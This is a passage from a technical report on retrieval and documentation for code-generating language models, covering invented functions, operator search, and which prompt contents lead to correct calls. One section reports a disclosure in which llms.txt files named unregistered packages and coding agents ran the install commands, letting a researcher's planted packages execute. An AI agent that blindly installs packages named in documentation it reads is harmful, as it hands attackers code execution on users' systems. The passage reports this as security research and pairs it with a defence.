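| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 85% | 45% → 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% → 68% | 15% → 55% |
| Code Llama 13B | 28% → 71% | 17% → 64% |

The claimed gain of 20 to 30% is the average rise over these two measures and a third, readability. The exact averages were 24, 30 and 32 percentage points. Because readability barely changed, the gains in running and correct code were larger than the claimed range suggests, at 26 to 47 points.

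Nobody counted invented functions, so it is unclear how much of the increase in code that ran came from fewer invented names. The models were small or old even in 2024, and stronger models would have had less room to improve. The test is also rough. Twenty yes-or-no results can't average 47%, so the scores must include partial marks or repeated attempts. In *AutoGEEval*, a later paper from the same university, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) criticise the task collection because it relies on experts to mark the code by hand, which is subjective and hard to repeat.

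With GPT-4o mini, the researchers also added the tables one at a time. The syntax table alone raised the share of code that ran from 47% to 55%. Adding any one of the three mined tables brought it to between 63% and 68%, and all four together reached 85%. The syntax table is official documentation in another form, so most of the gain came from the mined knowledge of which operators go together. Results for the three mined tables differ by at most one task in 20, which is too little to tell which table is best.

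### What "validated" means

The developers of these libraries checked different things:

| Library | What they checked | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `similarity_dedup` | one example with a known answer | data unlike the example |
| Data-Juicer | automated tests covering over 85% of the code | whether output from operators that call a model is any good |
| DataFlow | connections between operators, and models trained on the output of whole pipelines | whether each operator does its own step well |
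| GEE-OPs | that scripts parse, and the relationships in 30 of them | whether the scripts run or give correct results |
| Geo-FuB | that scripts parse, and the purposes of 150 groups | the order and arguments of the calls |

A function can pass a test that runs every line of its code and still contain a bug. The example for `similarity_dedup` reaches 100% coverage and returns the right result, but if two products have blank descriptions, the function divides zero by zero and the program stops. A person reading the code might miss this, but a second test with blank descriptions would reveal it.

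Tests with known answers do not suit every operator. If an operator asks a language model to rewrite a text, many outputs are acceptable, and they may change when the model does. Liang and colleagues judged DataFlow's pipelines by training models on the data the pipelines produced. For example, a model trained on fewer than 100,000 examples from their database-query pipeline beat one trained on an existing set of 2.5 million by over 3% in the accuracy of the queries when run. That is good evidence that the pipeline works as a whole, but it could still contain a weak operator.

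Library maintainers could check operators that have definite answers with tests like those in AutoGEEval, and rerun them after every update. Wu and colleagues built AutoGEEval to grade models. Each of its 1,325 tests covers a single Earth Engine function and contains the function's header, reference code, a list of parameter values, the output type and the expected answer. A language model drafted the tests from the official documentation, and experts reviewed them.

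### Entries that go out of date

A correct entry can become wrong when the operator changes. Suppose the company raises the default threshold of `similarity_dedup` from 0.8 to 0.85 and nobody updates the entry. If a user then asks for a threshold of 0.8, the model leaves the argument out because the entry still lists 0.8 as the default. The code runs, but it keeps records with a similarity of 0.82 that should have been removed. Running the entry's only example would not reveal the error, because the example sets the threshold explicitly.

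Maintainers can prevent this error by generating the argument list from the code, since Python can read a function's signature automatically. Descriptions are harder to keep current, because a program can't easily tell when a sentence is no longer true. Updates to outside packages such as pandas can also break an operator whose code hasn't changed, so the tests need to run again with each new version. Even a corrected entry helps only if the model follows it instead of what it learned in training.

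Knowledge mined from scripts can become outdated as usage changes. GEE-OPs pools scripts from September 2015 to September 2024 in a single set of counts, so a combination of operators that users abandoned in 2018 would still look popular because of the earlier scripts.

Official documentation can also be wrong, and a model that follows it will repeat the error. Many websites now publish `llms.txt` and `llms-full.txt` files, which summarise their content for AI agents. The researcher Alon Hertz collected 8,265 of these files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that 120 of the files (about 1.5%), each on a different site, named packages or domains that nobody had registered.

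Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that sent him a signal when installed. The first signal came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens more followed. In *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, Heaton (2026) reports that the 120 files contained 227 install commands and that the signals showed coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had run them.

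A model that helped write the documentation may have invented some of the names. Others probably came from renamed or abandoned packages and typos. Heaton argues that such mistakes used to do little harm, because a developer who found a package missing would look for the right one. An agent simply runs the command, which gives attackers the same opening as slopsquatting. A company can avoid this by checking every package name in its library against its own list of approved packages rather than the registry, where Hertz's packages would have passed.

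### Writing documentation automatically

Maintainers could ask a language model to write the entries, but the model may invent functions in the documentation. Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* using AutoDoc, a system that documents public functions and classes from answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They used the site because official documentation is often outdated or incomplete.

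AutoDoc searches for posts about seven aspects of each function or class, such as what it does, how fast it is and what the alternatives are. GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from each post, then checks in a separate step whether each fact follows from the post and discards those that do not. Finally, it merges the remaining facts and removes repetition.

Two of the researchers labelled AutoDoc's statements about 48 functions and classes from Java, Android, Kotlin and TensorFlow, and found 96.2% correct. GPT-4o reached 90.4 to 93.2% when it wrote from memory. About a third of AutoDoc's correct statements were missing from the official documentation. Without the checking step, accuracy fell from 96% to 92.3% on a sample of ten.

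Of the 38 false statements, five copied errors from the posts, 14 came from the model misreading a correct post, and 19 had no source. One of these 19 described a `delete()` method that removes the last element of Java's `LinkedList`, which has no such method. Kou and colleagues trace such inventions to the final step, in which the model fills gaps from memory when the search has found few useful posts. The check comes before that step, so it can't catch them.

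Accuracy was 99.1% for the most popular functions and classes but 91.1% for the least popular, where developers probably need documentation most. The problem is worse for a company's private operators, because Stack Overflow has no posts about them. A model could draft their descriptions from the code, but every function name in the draft would need checking against the code. A lookup in the class's list of methods would have caught the `LinkedList` error.

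## Finding the right operators for a task

Even when every entry is correct, the model can use an operator only if the prompt includes its entry. The simplest way to ensure this is to list the whole library in the prompt.

### When a library needs search

Jain and colleagues shortened the documentation of cloud functions to a description and a specification, which averaged 95 tokens (words or word fragments) per function. At that length, the company's 200 operators would take about 19,000 tokens, which current models can read easily. A library of 10,000 operators would take about 950,000 tokens and nearly fill a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens.

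Many entries are longer. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the definitions of 120 cloud tools took 56,000 to 166,000 tokens, or roughly 470 to 1,400 per tool, depending on how the model splits text. A tool here is a function that a model calls directly instead of writing code around it. Most experiments with large collections use tools, but picking a tool from a long list is much like picking an operator.

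Models also choose less reliably from long lists, though it is unclear how long a list must be to cause problems. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Tool search tool* puts the threshold at 30 to 50 tools. Anthropic also recommends search once definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, or about 105 operators at 95 tokens each. However, in *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 gave exact answers about 77% of the time with 50 to 300 tools listed. It failed completely only at about 494 tools, when the definitions overflowed its context window. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 87% with 500 tools to 65% with 2,000.

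Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026), in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, gave Amazon's small model Nova Micro lists of 10 to 7,278 tools. With the full list in the prompt, the model's first choice was right for 85% of requests with the shortest list and 12% with the longest. When a search first cut the list to 15 tools, it was right for 81% and 39%. Part of the drop occurred because the longest list did not fit, so the test program cut it off alphabetically and the model never saw 4,023 of the tools. The paper reports that search starts to do better near 500 tools, but the results in its appendix show search already ahead by 7 to 17 points in the range from 50 to 1,000.

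All of these models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which can probably handle longer lists. For the company's 200 operators, listing them all is reasonable, and search would mainly save money. A library of thousands needs search. At 7,278 tools, a thousand requests cost $4.48 with the full list and about $0.07 with search.

### Ranking by shared words

The oldest way of ranking still in wide use is keyword scoring, usually with a formula called BM25. For a request $q$ and a description $d$, it adds up a score for every word $w$ of the request:

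$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_{w,d}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{w,d} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$N$ is the number of descriptions, $n_w$ the number that contain the word, $f_{w,d}$ how often the word occurs in $d$, $|d|$ the length of $d$ in words, and $L$ the average length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction rises with each occurrence of the word, but by less each time, and is lower for longer descriptions. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control these two effects.

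Suppose the library had only three operators and the request were "remove similar records, keep smallest id". The table uses the settings of *LIBRA* (2026), a system for building and searching tool libraries: $k_1 = 1.5$, $b = 0.75$, and all words in lower case but otherwise unchanged.

| Operator | Description | "similar" | "records" | "id" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `similarity_dedup` | removes records too similar to one with a smaller id | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
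| `sort_table` | sorts the records by a column such as id | 0 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| `exact_dedup` | removes exact copies of records | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

"Similar" occurs in one of the three descriptions, so its logarithm is $\ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98$. That description has ten words, compared with an average of eight, so the fraction is $2.5/2.78 = 0.90$ and the product is 0.88. "Records" occurs in all three descriptions and adds little to the score. "Remove" adds nothing, because the descriptions contain "removes". Many search programs avoid this mismatch by reducing words to their stems first.

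The right operator scores highest by a clear margin here, but only because the user happened to write "similar". If the request were "delete listings that are almost the same", the only word it shared with any description would be "the", in `sort_table`, so the sorting operator would score 0.93 and both duplicate removers would score zero. In a library of 200 operators, "the" would be common and have almost no weight, but any operator with "listings" in its description would still outrank the right one.

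Sorathiya and colleagues describe a real request for a system to analyze emotion in a Russian telecom company's phone calls. BM25 missed the right tool, a Russian speech-emotion model whose name shared no keywords with the request.

Better descriptions help, and they can be short. The same researchers deleted parts of the entries for 1,000 tools and counted how often BM25 put the right tool in its top 15. It did so 91% of the time with full descriptions, 89% with only the first sentence, and 13% with only the name. Having a language model expand the bare names raised the last figure to 47%, though it left the summary blank for 867 of them because the name gave too little to go on. In this test, one accurate sentence per tool therefore worked better than having a model fill in missing descriptions afterwards.

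### Ranking by meaning

Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the request's vector $u$ and the description's vector $v$:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

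For example, using made-up two-number vectors, a request at $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.96 against a description at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and 0.6 against one at $(1, 0)$. The program computes the library's vectors once, in advance, so each new request needs only one pass through the network and a quick comparison.

The vector for "Delete listings that are almost the same" should now be close to the one for `similarity_dedup`. It should also be close to the one for `exact_dedup`, because both operator descriptions are about removing duplicates, and the difference between near and exact duplicates, which matters to the user, may barely change the vectors.

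In *HumanMCP*'s test with 2,000 tools, choosing from BM25's top ten lowered Gemini's accuracy from 65% to 59%, because the right tool was missing from the ten for 39% of requests. The best semantic search raised accuracy to 76%. Sorathiya and colleagues tested search over 7,278 tools. BM25 had the right tool in its top 15 for 55% of requests, and two embedding models did for about 62%.

### Choosing from a shortlist

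An embedding model processes the request and each operator's description separately, so it can't compare them in detail. A re-ranker is a second model that can, because it reads the request together with one description and returns a score for the pair. It has to run once per candidate for every request, which is too slow for a whole library but fast enough for a shortlist. A language model can then read the remaining entries together and rank them or pick one.

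*Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (2026), on translating Go code into Rust, selects library functions in three stages. Embedding search picks 35 candidates from packages that may offer thousands of functions, a re-ranker scores them, and a language model sets the final order. Retrieving more than 35 candidates added few functions that the task needed.

Because no later stage can recover an operator that the first search left out, the chance of the right operator coming first is a product:

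$$P(\text{first}) = P(\text{on the shortlist}) \times P(\text{first} \mid \text{on the shortlist})$$

For 7,278 tools, Sorathiya and colleagues measured about 0.56 for the first factor and 0.70 for the second, which multiply to about 0.39. The first search caused about 70% of the wrong choices in their full test. Replacing Nova Micro with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4 as the final judge added only 3 points.

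The results make it doubtful that a better first search would solve the problem. The best embedding model put the right tool on the shortlist for 62.5% of requests instead of 54.9%, but the final choice was right for 39.7% instead of 38.8%. If the judge had stayed equally accurate, the final figure would have been about 44%, so it must have mostly failed to pick the right tools that embeddings added to the shortlist. The collection also contains near-identical tools, so some choices counted as wrong would have done the job.

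### What to search with

So far the search text has been the user's request, which works when the request describes one step. But suppose someone at the company writes, "Read the suppliers' PDF price lists, remove near-duplicate products and translate the rest into German." A single search would combine all three steps, and the top three results may all be about duplicates.

The agent in Liang and colleagues' DataFlow library splits such a request into steps and searches once for each. *TICoder* (2026), a system for writing code inside an existing project, has a model write a short piece of code for each planned step, then searches the project for functions that resemble it, on the view that code is easier to match with other code than with a sentence.

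Another option is to let the model write a first draft from memory and search with that. In their retrieval experiments, Jain and colleagues search with only the model's first attempt at the call, leaving out the rest of the prompt. An invented name is useful because it usually describes the intended operation. The draft `drop_near_duplicates` from the running example describes `similarity_dedup` quite well. But a keyword search has to split the name at its underscores. *LIBRA*'s settings treat the whole name as one word, which no entry contains.

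An early example is *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, January 2024), which has language models complete functions in existing Python projects. The program first lists every function, class and attribute in the project, with parameters and any description. The model writes a draft, and the program finds the listed items closest in meaning to each line. It adds the 20 best matches to the prompt as comments, and the model tries again, up to three times.

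In the paper's main example, a function has to return the documents most relevant to a keyword. The model's draft sorts the documents by `x.score`, an attribute that doesn't exist. A search with the unfinished code finds only `find_by_keyword`, which the code already calls. A search with the draft finds `relevance`, the project's real function for this purpose, because "score" and "relevance" are close in meaning. The model calls `relevance` on its next attempt. The paper marks the result as correct, but the new code passes the keyword first, while the specification of `relevance` lists the document first. Both arguments are text, so Python would not raise an error.

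The test covered 440 tasks and four small models. The share of calls that matched the original exactly rose from between 4.8 and 8.3% to between 5.9 and 13.4%. The paper reports these small absolute gains as relative improvements of 24 to 61%. Scores were low partly because the researchers excluded tasks that a model had solved without help. Most of the gain came from retrieval in general, since searching with the unfinished code gave exact-match rates of 4.8 to 11.6%, and searching with the draft added at most 1.8 points. In a sample of 20 tasks per model, with 22 to 25 calls in each sample, the search added the right function to the prompt for only three to six calls, usually because the draft was too different from the correct code for the search to find it.

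A second experiment comes closer to counting invented functions. GPT-3.5 wrote tests for JavaScript packages, and the researchers selected 622 cases that crashed with errors typical of calling a function that does not exist. After a search using the calls in the failed test as the query, the model wrote a version without such an error in 27% of cases and a passing version in 17%.

Searching with a draft can also retrieve the wrong operator. If the model's first attempt at the near-duplicate task calls the real `drop_duplicates`, the search will favour `exact_dedup`.

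### A company's own functions: ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage internal work, and its customers extend it with JavaScript. Reusable pieces of that JavaScript, called Script Includes, are close to what this report calls operators, although they have not necessarily been checked. In *DeepCodeSeek*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2025) tried to use the code a developer has typed so far to predict which Script Include the developer needs next. The developer doesn't write a request, so the system has to infer one.

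One study collected 850 pieces of unfinished code and removed every mention of the right Script Include. A language model judged the developer's intention clear in 705 of them, and the main results cover only those. Without retrieval, a model named the right Script Include in 5% of cases. The searchable collection held 277 Script Includes, with 3,337 functions. Indexing short documentation grouped by Script Include put the right one in the top five results in 58% of cases, compared with 37% for the initial index.

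The researchers compared three search texts, all with embeddings, and used BM25 as a baseline:

| Search text | Right one in top 5 | Right one in top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 baseline | 26.7% | 53.0% |
| The code before the cursor | 58.2% | 85.4% |
| A model's description of the developer's aim | 63.4% | 82.9% |
| A model's guess at the missing code | 63.9% | 87.9% |

According to the paper, its best method more than doubles BM25's accuracy. This is true of top-5, top-10 and top-20 accuracy, but not of top-40 accuracy, which is the figure given in the abstract.

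One of their examples shows how a description can lose information. The developer's code loops over two lists to find members in common, and the right Script Include is `ArrayUtil`, which works on lists. Searching with the code ranked it first. The model's description mentioned users and group membership, and searching with that ranked `ArrayUtil` second, behind a Script Include that handles database records.

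Autocompletion has to respond while the developer types, so the team also trained a very small re-ranker, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. Given the code and one entry, it outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the entry is useful. The team first trained it on public JavaScript and TypeScript examples, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards (here +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one). This second stage used 204 examples that Claude 3.7 wrote based on Script Includes absent from the test. Training on these examples alone failed because the model overfitted or lost what it had learned earlier.

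After the trained model re-ranked the candidates, the right Script Include was in the top five in 68.6% of cases. The untrained version reached 61.8%, and an untrained model 13 times its size reached 66.1% but took about two and a half times as long. The trained model's lead over the larger model is about 17 of 705 cases. In a slightly different set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.6% as the re-ranker, so the small model's advantage is speed. Esakkiraja and colleagues measured only whether the right Script Include was on the list, not whether the finished code worked or contained fewer invented functions.

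### Operators that fit together

All these rankings score each entry separately, which causes trouble when a task needs several. *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for flights, a hotel, the weather and a currency conversion. The request describes the flights in most detail, so an embedding search returns three flight tools and a hotel tool. All four are relevant, but none covers the weather or the currency conversion. On ToolBench, a large collection of tool tasks, one trained search found 69% of the needed tools in its top three results but the complete set for only 40% of requests.

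Hong and colleagues score whole sets instead. For a request $x$ and a set of tools $E$,

$$F(x, E) = F_{\text{set}}(E) + F_{\text{align}}(x, E)$$

where $F_{\text{align}}$ measures how well the set matches the request and $F_{\text{set}}$ adds up a learned score for every pair of tools in it. The pair scores depend on the size of the set. Currency and weather tools, for instance, occur together in 0.4% of ToolBench's two-tool sets and 23% of its four-tool sets. Scoring every possible set would take too long, so the program first picks 20 promising tools and then compares the sets of up to five that they can form.

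This method retrieved the complete set of tools in its top five results for 77.6% of requests, compared with 70.0% for the best earlier method. An agent then solved 69.7% of tasks, as judged by GPT-4, about 3 points more than with the best rival after the researchers gave both methods the same extra training. The gain depends on about 200,000 requests with known tool sets, which a company with a private library will not have. Counts of how often operators occur together in old scripts, like those in GEE-OPs, might substitute for this data.

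Even if two operators have been used together before, the output of one may not suit the other. In the price-list request, suppose `pdf_to_table` returns product numbers as text and `similarity_dedup` expects whole numbers. The code runs, but text sorts "100" before "31", so the filter keeps record 100 and drops record 31. A search could prevent this by comparing the "reads" and "returns" lines of the two entries.

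In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with many tools, an agent can search for tools by the type of data it has, the type it wants, or both. If no single tool converts one to the other, the search reports this and suggests looking for a type in between. For the price lists, a search for a tool that turns a PDF into a German table would fail, and the agent would first look for one that turns a PDF into a table. DataFlow's agent checks the candidates for each step in a similar way and writes a new operator when none fits. Systems that always return exactly $k$ operators, as DataGovAgent does, cannot report that no operator fits.

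A program can fail even when the system retrieves all the right functions. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) tested retrieval of a project's own functions. In one group of 13 tasks, the system found exactly the right functions every time, but three of the programs still failed their tests.

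## What the prompt must say about each operator

Once the search has found `similarity_dedup`, the model has to write a correct call from its library entry, and each part of the entry makes the prompt longer. Jain and colleagues found that the specification matters most, whereas Chen and colleagues found that example code matters most.

### Copying instead of recalling

A language model writes code one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability based on all the text before it. If the prompt contains only the near-duplicate request, the probabilities for the function's name come from training, and a plausible but invented name such as `drop_near_duplicates` can be the most probable. Models readily reuse strings from their prompts, so if the prompt also contains the library entry, the model can copy the function name `similarity_dedup` and the argument names `text_column`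 and `id_column` instead of having to recall them.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on StarCoder2-15B using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns text a lower probability. For rare cloud functions, adding documentation to the prompt lowered the perplexity of the correct name, even though the search sometimes returned the wrong page.

Copying helps only with details the entry contains. The threshold value of 0.9 has to come from the user's request, and the model must work out that the table is called `df`. A model can also copy a detail that does not suit the task.

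### Names, descriptions and specifications

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the documentation a model needs by giving the small open model StarCoder2-3B the CloudAPIBench tasks. For each task, they supplied text about only the correct function and varied how much of that text the model saw.

| Text added to the prompt | Average tokens added | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
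| Name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Specification (name and arguments) | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

The description was one sentence for Microsoft's functions and five for Amazon's. The specification listed the required and optional arguments without explaining them. The researchers cut off the full documentation at 5,000 characters.

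The name alone raised the valid invocation rate by only 11 points. A model that copies the right name can't invent one, so most of the remaining failures were probably wrong arguments. Listing the arguments took about 17 more tokens and added 34 points. Full documentation gained another 12 tasks out of 622 over the specification but was 13 times as long. The later experiments used the description plus the specification.

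The description made almost no difference here, but the model had little need for it in this test. The comment in each task already explained what the call should achieve, and a language model had written that comment from the function's description. The prompt also contained only one function, so the model did not have to choose. If a search returns both `similarity_dedup` and `exact_dedup`, the model needs the descriptions to tell them apart.

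The valid invocation rate also favours specifications, because it checks only whether the arguments fit the function's header. If a model wrote `threshold=90` because it mistook the threshold for a percentage, the call would still count as valid. Only a description of the argument or an example could prevent that mistake.

### Adding a working example

Chen and colleagues used a stricter measure in a March 2025 test of four Python libraries that appear in relatively little public code. Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas are for data analysis, and Ivy is for machine learning. On GitHub, fewer than 100,000 Python files import each library, compared with about five million for pandas. For each of 1,017 functions, they stored a document containing a description that includes the function's header, a list of parameters with explanations, and one code example.

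They also built the tasks from example code, recording each example's output and then removing the line that called the function and everything after it. The model saw the remaining lines and the expected output, and had to write the missing call. For Ivy's `add` function, for instance, it saw the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and the output [5, 7, 9]. An answer passed only if it produced the same output when run, so the pass rate measures task success.

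The four models were GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (32 and 7 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The table gives their average pass rates. For the third column, the five documents came from a BM25 keyword search.

| Library | No documents | Five retrieved documents | Right document only | Right document, example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18% | 59% | 75% | 52% |
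| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 74% | 45% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% | 81% | 67% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% | 91% | 82% |

The paper's headline gain of 83 to 220% is relative, and the absolute gain from no documents to five retrieved ones is 34 to 41 points. Ivy started highest, probably because its functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, which models handle well. Documentation also raised the pandas average from 56% to 80%.

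Some failures remained even when the model had the right document. DeepSeek-Coder added the argument `min_periods=1` to a Polars call that did not need it. No model could correctly use the Polars function `ewm_std`, which has eight parameters, although its document included an example of correct use.

### Seven kinds of damage

To learn which parts of a document matter, Chen and colleagues damaged the documents in seven ways and reran the tests with five retrieved documents. They damaged function names separately in the text (the description and parameter list) and in the example code. The changes below are relative to each model's pass rate with undamaged documents and are averaged over the four libraries. The ranges cover the four models.

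| Damage | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Delete the description | −10% to +3% |
| Delete the parameter list | 0% to +3% |
| Delete the example code | −75% to −58% |
| Add the prefix `func_` to the function's name | in the text −8% to −3%, in the example −37% to −5% |
| Replace the name with a synonym | in the text −14% to −7%, in the example −13% to −3% |
| Add a made-up parameter to the text | −6% to −2% |
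| Rename the parameters in the text | −14% to −5% |

The `func_` test gives the most direct evidence that models copy function names from examples, even when the functions don't exist. The test added the prefix to names in the documents but not in the library. When the prefix was in the example, GPT-4o mini's pass rate on Ibis fell from 63% to 10%, although the description in the same document still gave the real name. When the prefix was only in the text, the rate was 65%. With the prefix in the example, the larger Qwen model's pass rate fell less, from 67% to 56%.

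In the example code, synonyms did less harm than the prefix. The researchers suggest that models can use the rest of the document to work out which of two very different names is right. Renamed parameters often did no harm because Python lets a program pass arguments by position, without naming them.

Deleting the example seems to do by far the most damage, much of it because the search then fails to find the right document. Without example code to match, BM25 put the right document in its top five for at most 8% of tasks, compared with 72 to 89% when the example was included. In the last column of the earlier table, the researchers removed this effect by supplying the right document directly. Deleting its example then lowered scores by 9 to 29 points. The description and parameter list alone still provided about half to four fifths of the gain from the full document.

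Deleting either the description or the parameter list had little effect, but both deletions left the model with a specification. It could still read the arguments in the function's header when the parameter list was deleted, and in the parameter list when the description was deleted. The small effect therefore does not mean that models can do without a specification.

### When the example contains the answer

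In all of these tests, Chen and colleagues built the task from the stored example, so the document contained the exact line the model had to write. They did this deliberately, to find the upper limit of what retrieval could achieve, but it means the example contributed so much partly because it contained the answer.

Another, fairer test used 133 Ivy functions that had more than one example. The model always received the right document, but the example in it was different from the one behind the task, and its code produced a different output. This test also included a fifth model, a version of Qwen trained to reason step by step before answering.

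| Model | No document | Full document | Example deleted | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 79% | 83% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 41% | 69% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 66% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 58% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The ranking reversed, and for every model the description and parameter list without an example beat the example alone, by 7 to 18 points. Adding the example to the description and parameter list made all four original models pass fewer tasks. Out of 133 tasks, the small Qwen model passed 16 fewer and the large one passed one fewer. The reasoning model passed two more, too few to prove much, but its written reasoning included steps that adapted the example to the new task.

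In one task, an example in the document misled Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The task needed `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 2, 'SAME')`, but the model copied `'VALID'` from the example. It also passed `strides` by name, although the function accepts it only by position. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each value, the model got both details right.

The only example in the entry for `similarity_dedup` sets `threshold=0.9`, so a model might write 0.9 for a user who wants the default. A second example that leaves the threshold out would show that the argument is optional.

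The overlap between tasks and examples also affects the comparison of search methods. In the main tests, BM25 put the right document in its top five for 72 to 89% of tasks, compared with 35 to 67% for OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large and 13 to 27% for the open model GTE. But the queries were lines copied word for word from the stored examples, which is ideal for a keyword search like BM25. When the documents contained different examples, BM25 and OpenAI's model both found the right document for 39% of tasks.

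Another test used plain-language requests for Polars functions. BM25 found the right document for only 31% of them, but the average pass rate still rose from 21% to 43%. Deleting the description hurt more in this test. BM25 then found the right document for only 15% of requests, and the pass rate fell to 33%. Deleting the example lowered the pass rate to 28%. This test does not settle the value of examples either, because GPT-4o had written each request from the stored example.

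### Why the two studies disagree

Leaked answers explain much of the difference between the two rankings, and differences in scoring explain some of the rest. In CloudAPIBench, a list of arguments is nearly sufficient for a valid call. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the output has to be right, so the model also needs to know which values to pass and what form they take. An example shows the model both.

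A call such as `ivy.add(x, y)` needs no argument names, but Amazon's cloud functions accept arguments only by name, as in `LifecycleHookName="my-hook"`. A model that does not know a long name like that has to guess it.

The two results are compatible. A model needs the specification to call an unfamiliar function, and examples help if they cover the intended use. Jain and colleagues never added an example on its own. Chen and colleagues removed the specification only when they tested examples alone, and pass rates fell. The experiments also used models of different sizes. StarCoder2-3B is smaller than any model in the 2025 study, where smaller models were more likely to copy an unsuitable example.

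### Functions that changed after training

A private operator has no older version in the model's memory, but a public library function often has one. In April 2026, *When LLMs Lag Behind* tested what happens when the prompt contradicts that memory. The researchers collected 270 changes that eight Python libraries had made after December 2023: 45 functions removed or being phased out in favour of a replacement, 128 with altered names, parameters or return types, and 97 new ones. They chose 11 models whose training ended before the changes, including GPT-4o mini and several sizes of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the changed function.

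The prompt contained a short note describing the change, either alone or with the function's documentation, which included its header, parameters and usage examples. The researchers measured an adoption rate, which is the share of programs that GPT-5 mini judged to use the change at least in part, and an executable rate, which is the share of those programs that run.

| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate among adopters |
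|---|---|---|
| Note describing the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Note and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

With only the note, models ignored the change in about a quarter of programs. With documentation, the share of all programs that both used the change and ran rose from about 32% to about 62%, estimated by multiplying the two rates.

Models had the most trouble with altered functions. Even with documentation, they adopted 87% of these changes, and only 58% of the resulting programs ran. The researchers suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most directly with what the model learned in training. Documentation did not always help. GPT-4o mini's executable rate on altered functions fell from 78% with the note alone to 70% with the documentation added.

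The researchers then asked the models to reason first, check their own code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary. This raised the average executable rate by about 7.5 percentage points, to about 74%. The paper's figure of 11% is the relative improvement. Most of the gain came from the self-check.

With all of this help, 195 of the 2,970 programs still ignored the change. Only 32 programs, about 1%, used just the old version, and 24 mixed old and new. Another 82 left the change out, mostly by calling an altered function without accounting for its new parameters. The two smallest models wrote nearly half of the 195 programs, and GPT-4o mini wrote three. These counts are rough because the judge disagreed with human labels on about 9% of a sample of 1,000 programs.

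GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` instead of `numpy.unique_values`, a function new in NumPy 2.0, and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. A company could reduce the risk of a model substituting an older function for a new operator by avoiding operator names that closely resemble those of well-known public functions.

Of the 19 programs that failed to use a newly added function, 12 called a function that does not exist, about 1% of all attempts at new functions. Invented details were more common in the 781 programs that used the right function but did not run. The researchers attributed 27% of these failures to wrong parameters and 16% to assumptions about behaviour that the documentation did not support, such as calling a method that the returned object does not have. Almost half of the 781 failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors.

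In one program, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new function `cubature` with `rule='genz-malek'`. The function and the parameter are real, but SciPy spells the rule `genz-malik`. Checking function and parameter names would not catch this error. A prompt entry that lists the allowed values would give the model the correct spelling to copy.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. In June 2026, Cipollone and colleagues tested stronger ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on filling in a missing call to PyTorch, NumPy or SciPy. Giving the models a description of the function with its name removed raised the share of correct names by 10 to 20 percentage points across all the models. They couldn't have copied the name from the description, so it must have helped them recall the name or understand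 which function the code needed.

Adding the library's version to the prompt changed some of the models' answers but did not improve their accuracy. So the `tested_with` line in the entry for `similarity_dedup` will probably not help a model choose the right arguments, though it is useful to maintainers.

When the models had to recite full parameter lists from memory, generally 6 to 14% of the parameters came from a different version of the library. Longer reasoning improved the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the PyTorch tasks, but the gap between stable and changed functions still widened in newer releases. Reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never learned reliably, so even strong models benefit from having the current specification in the prompt.

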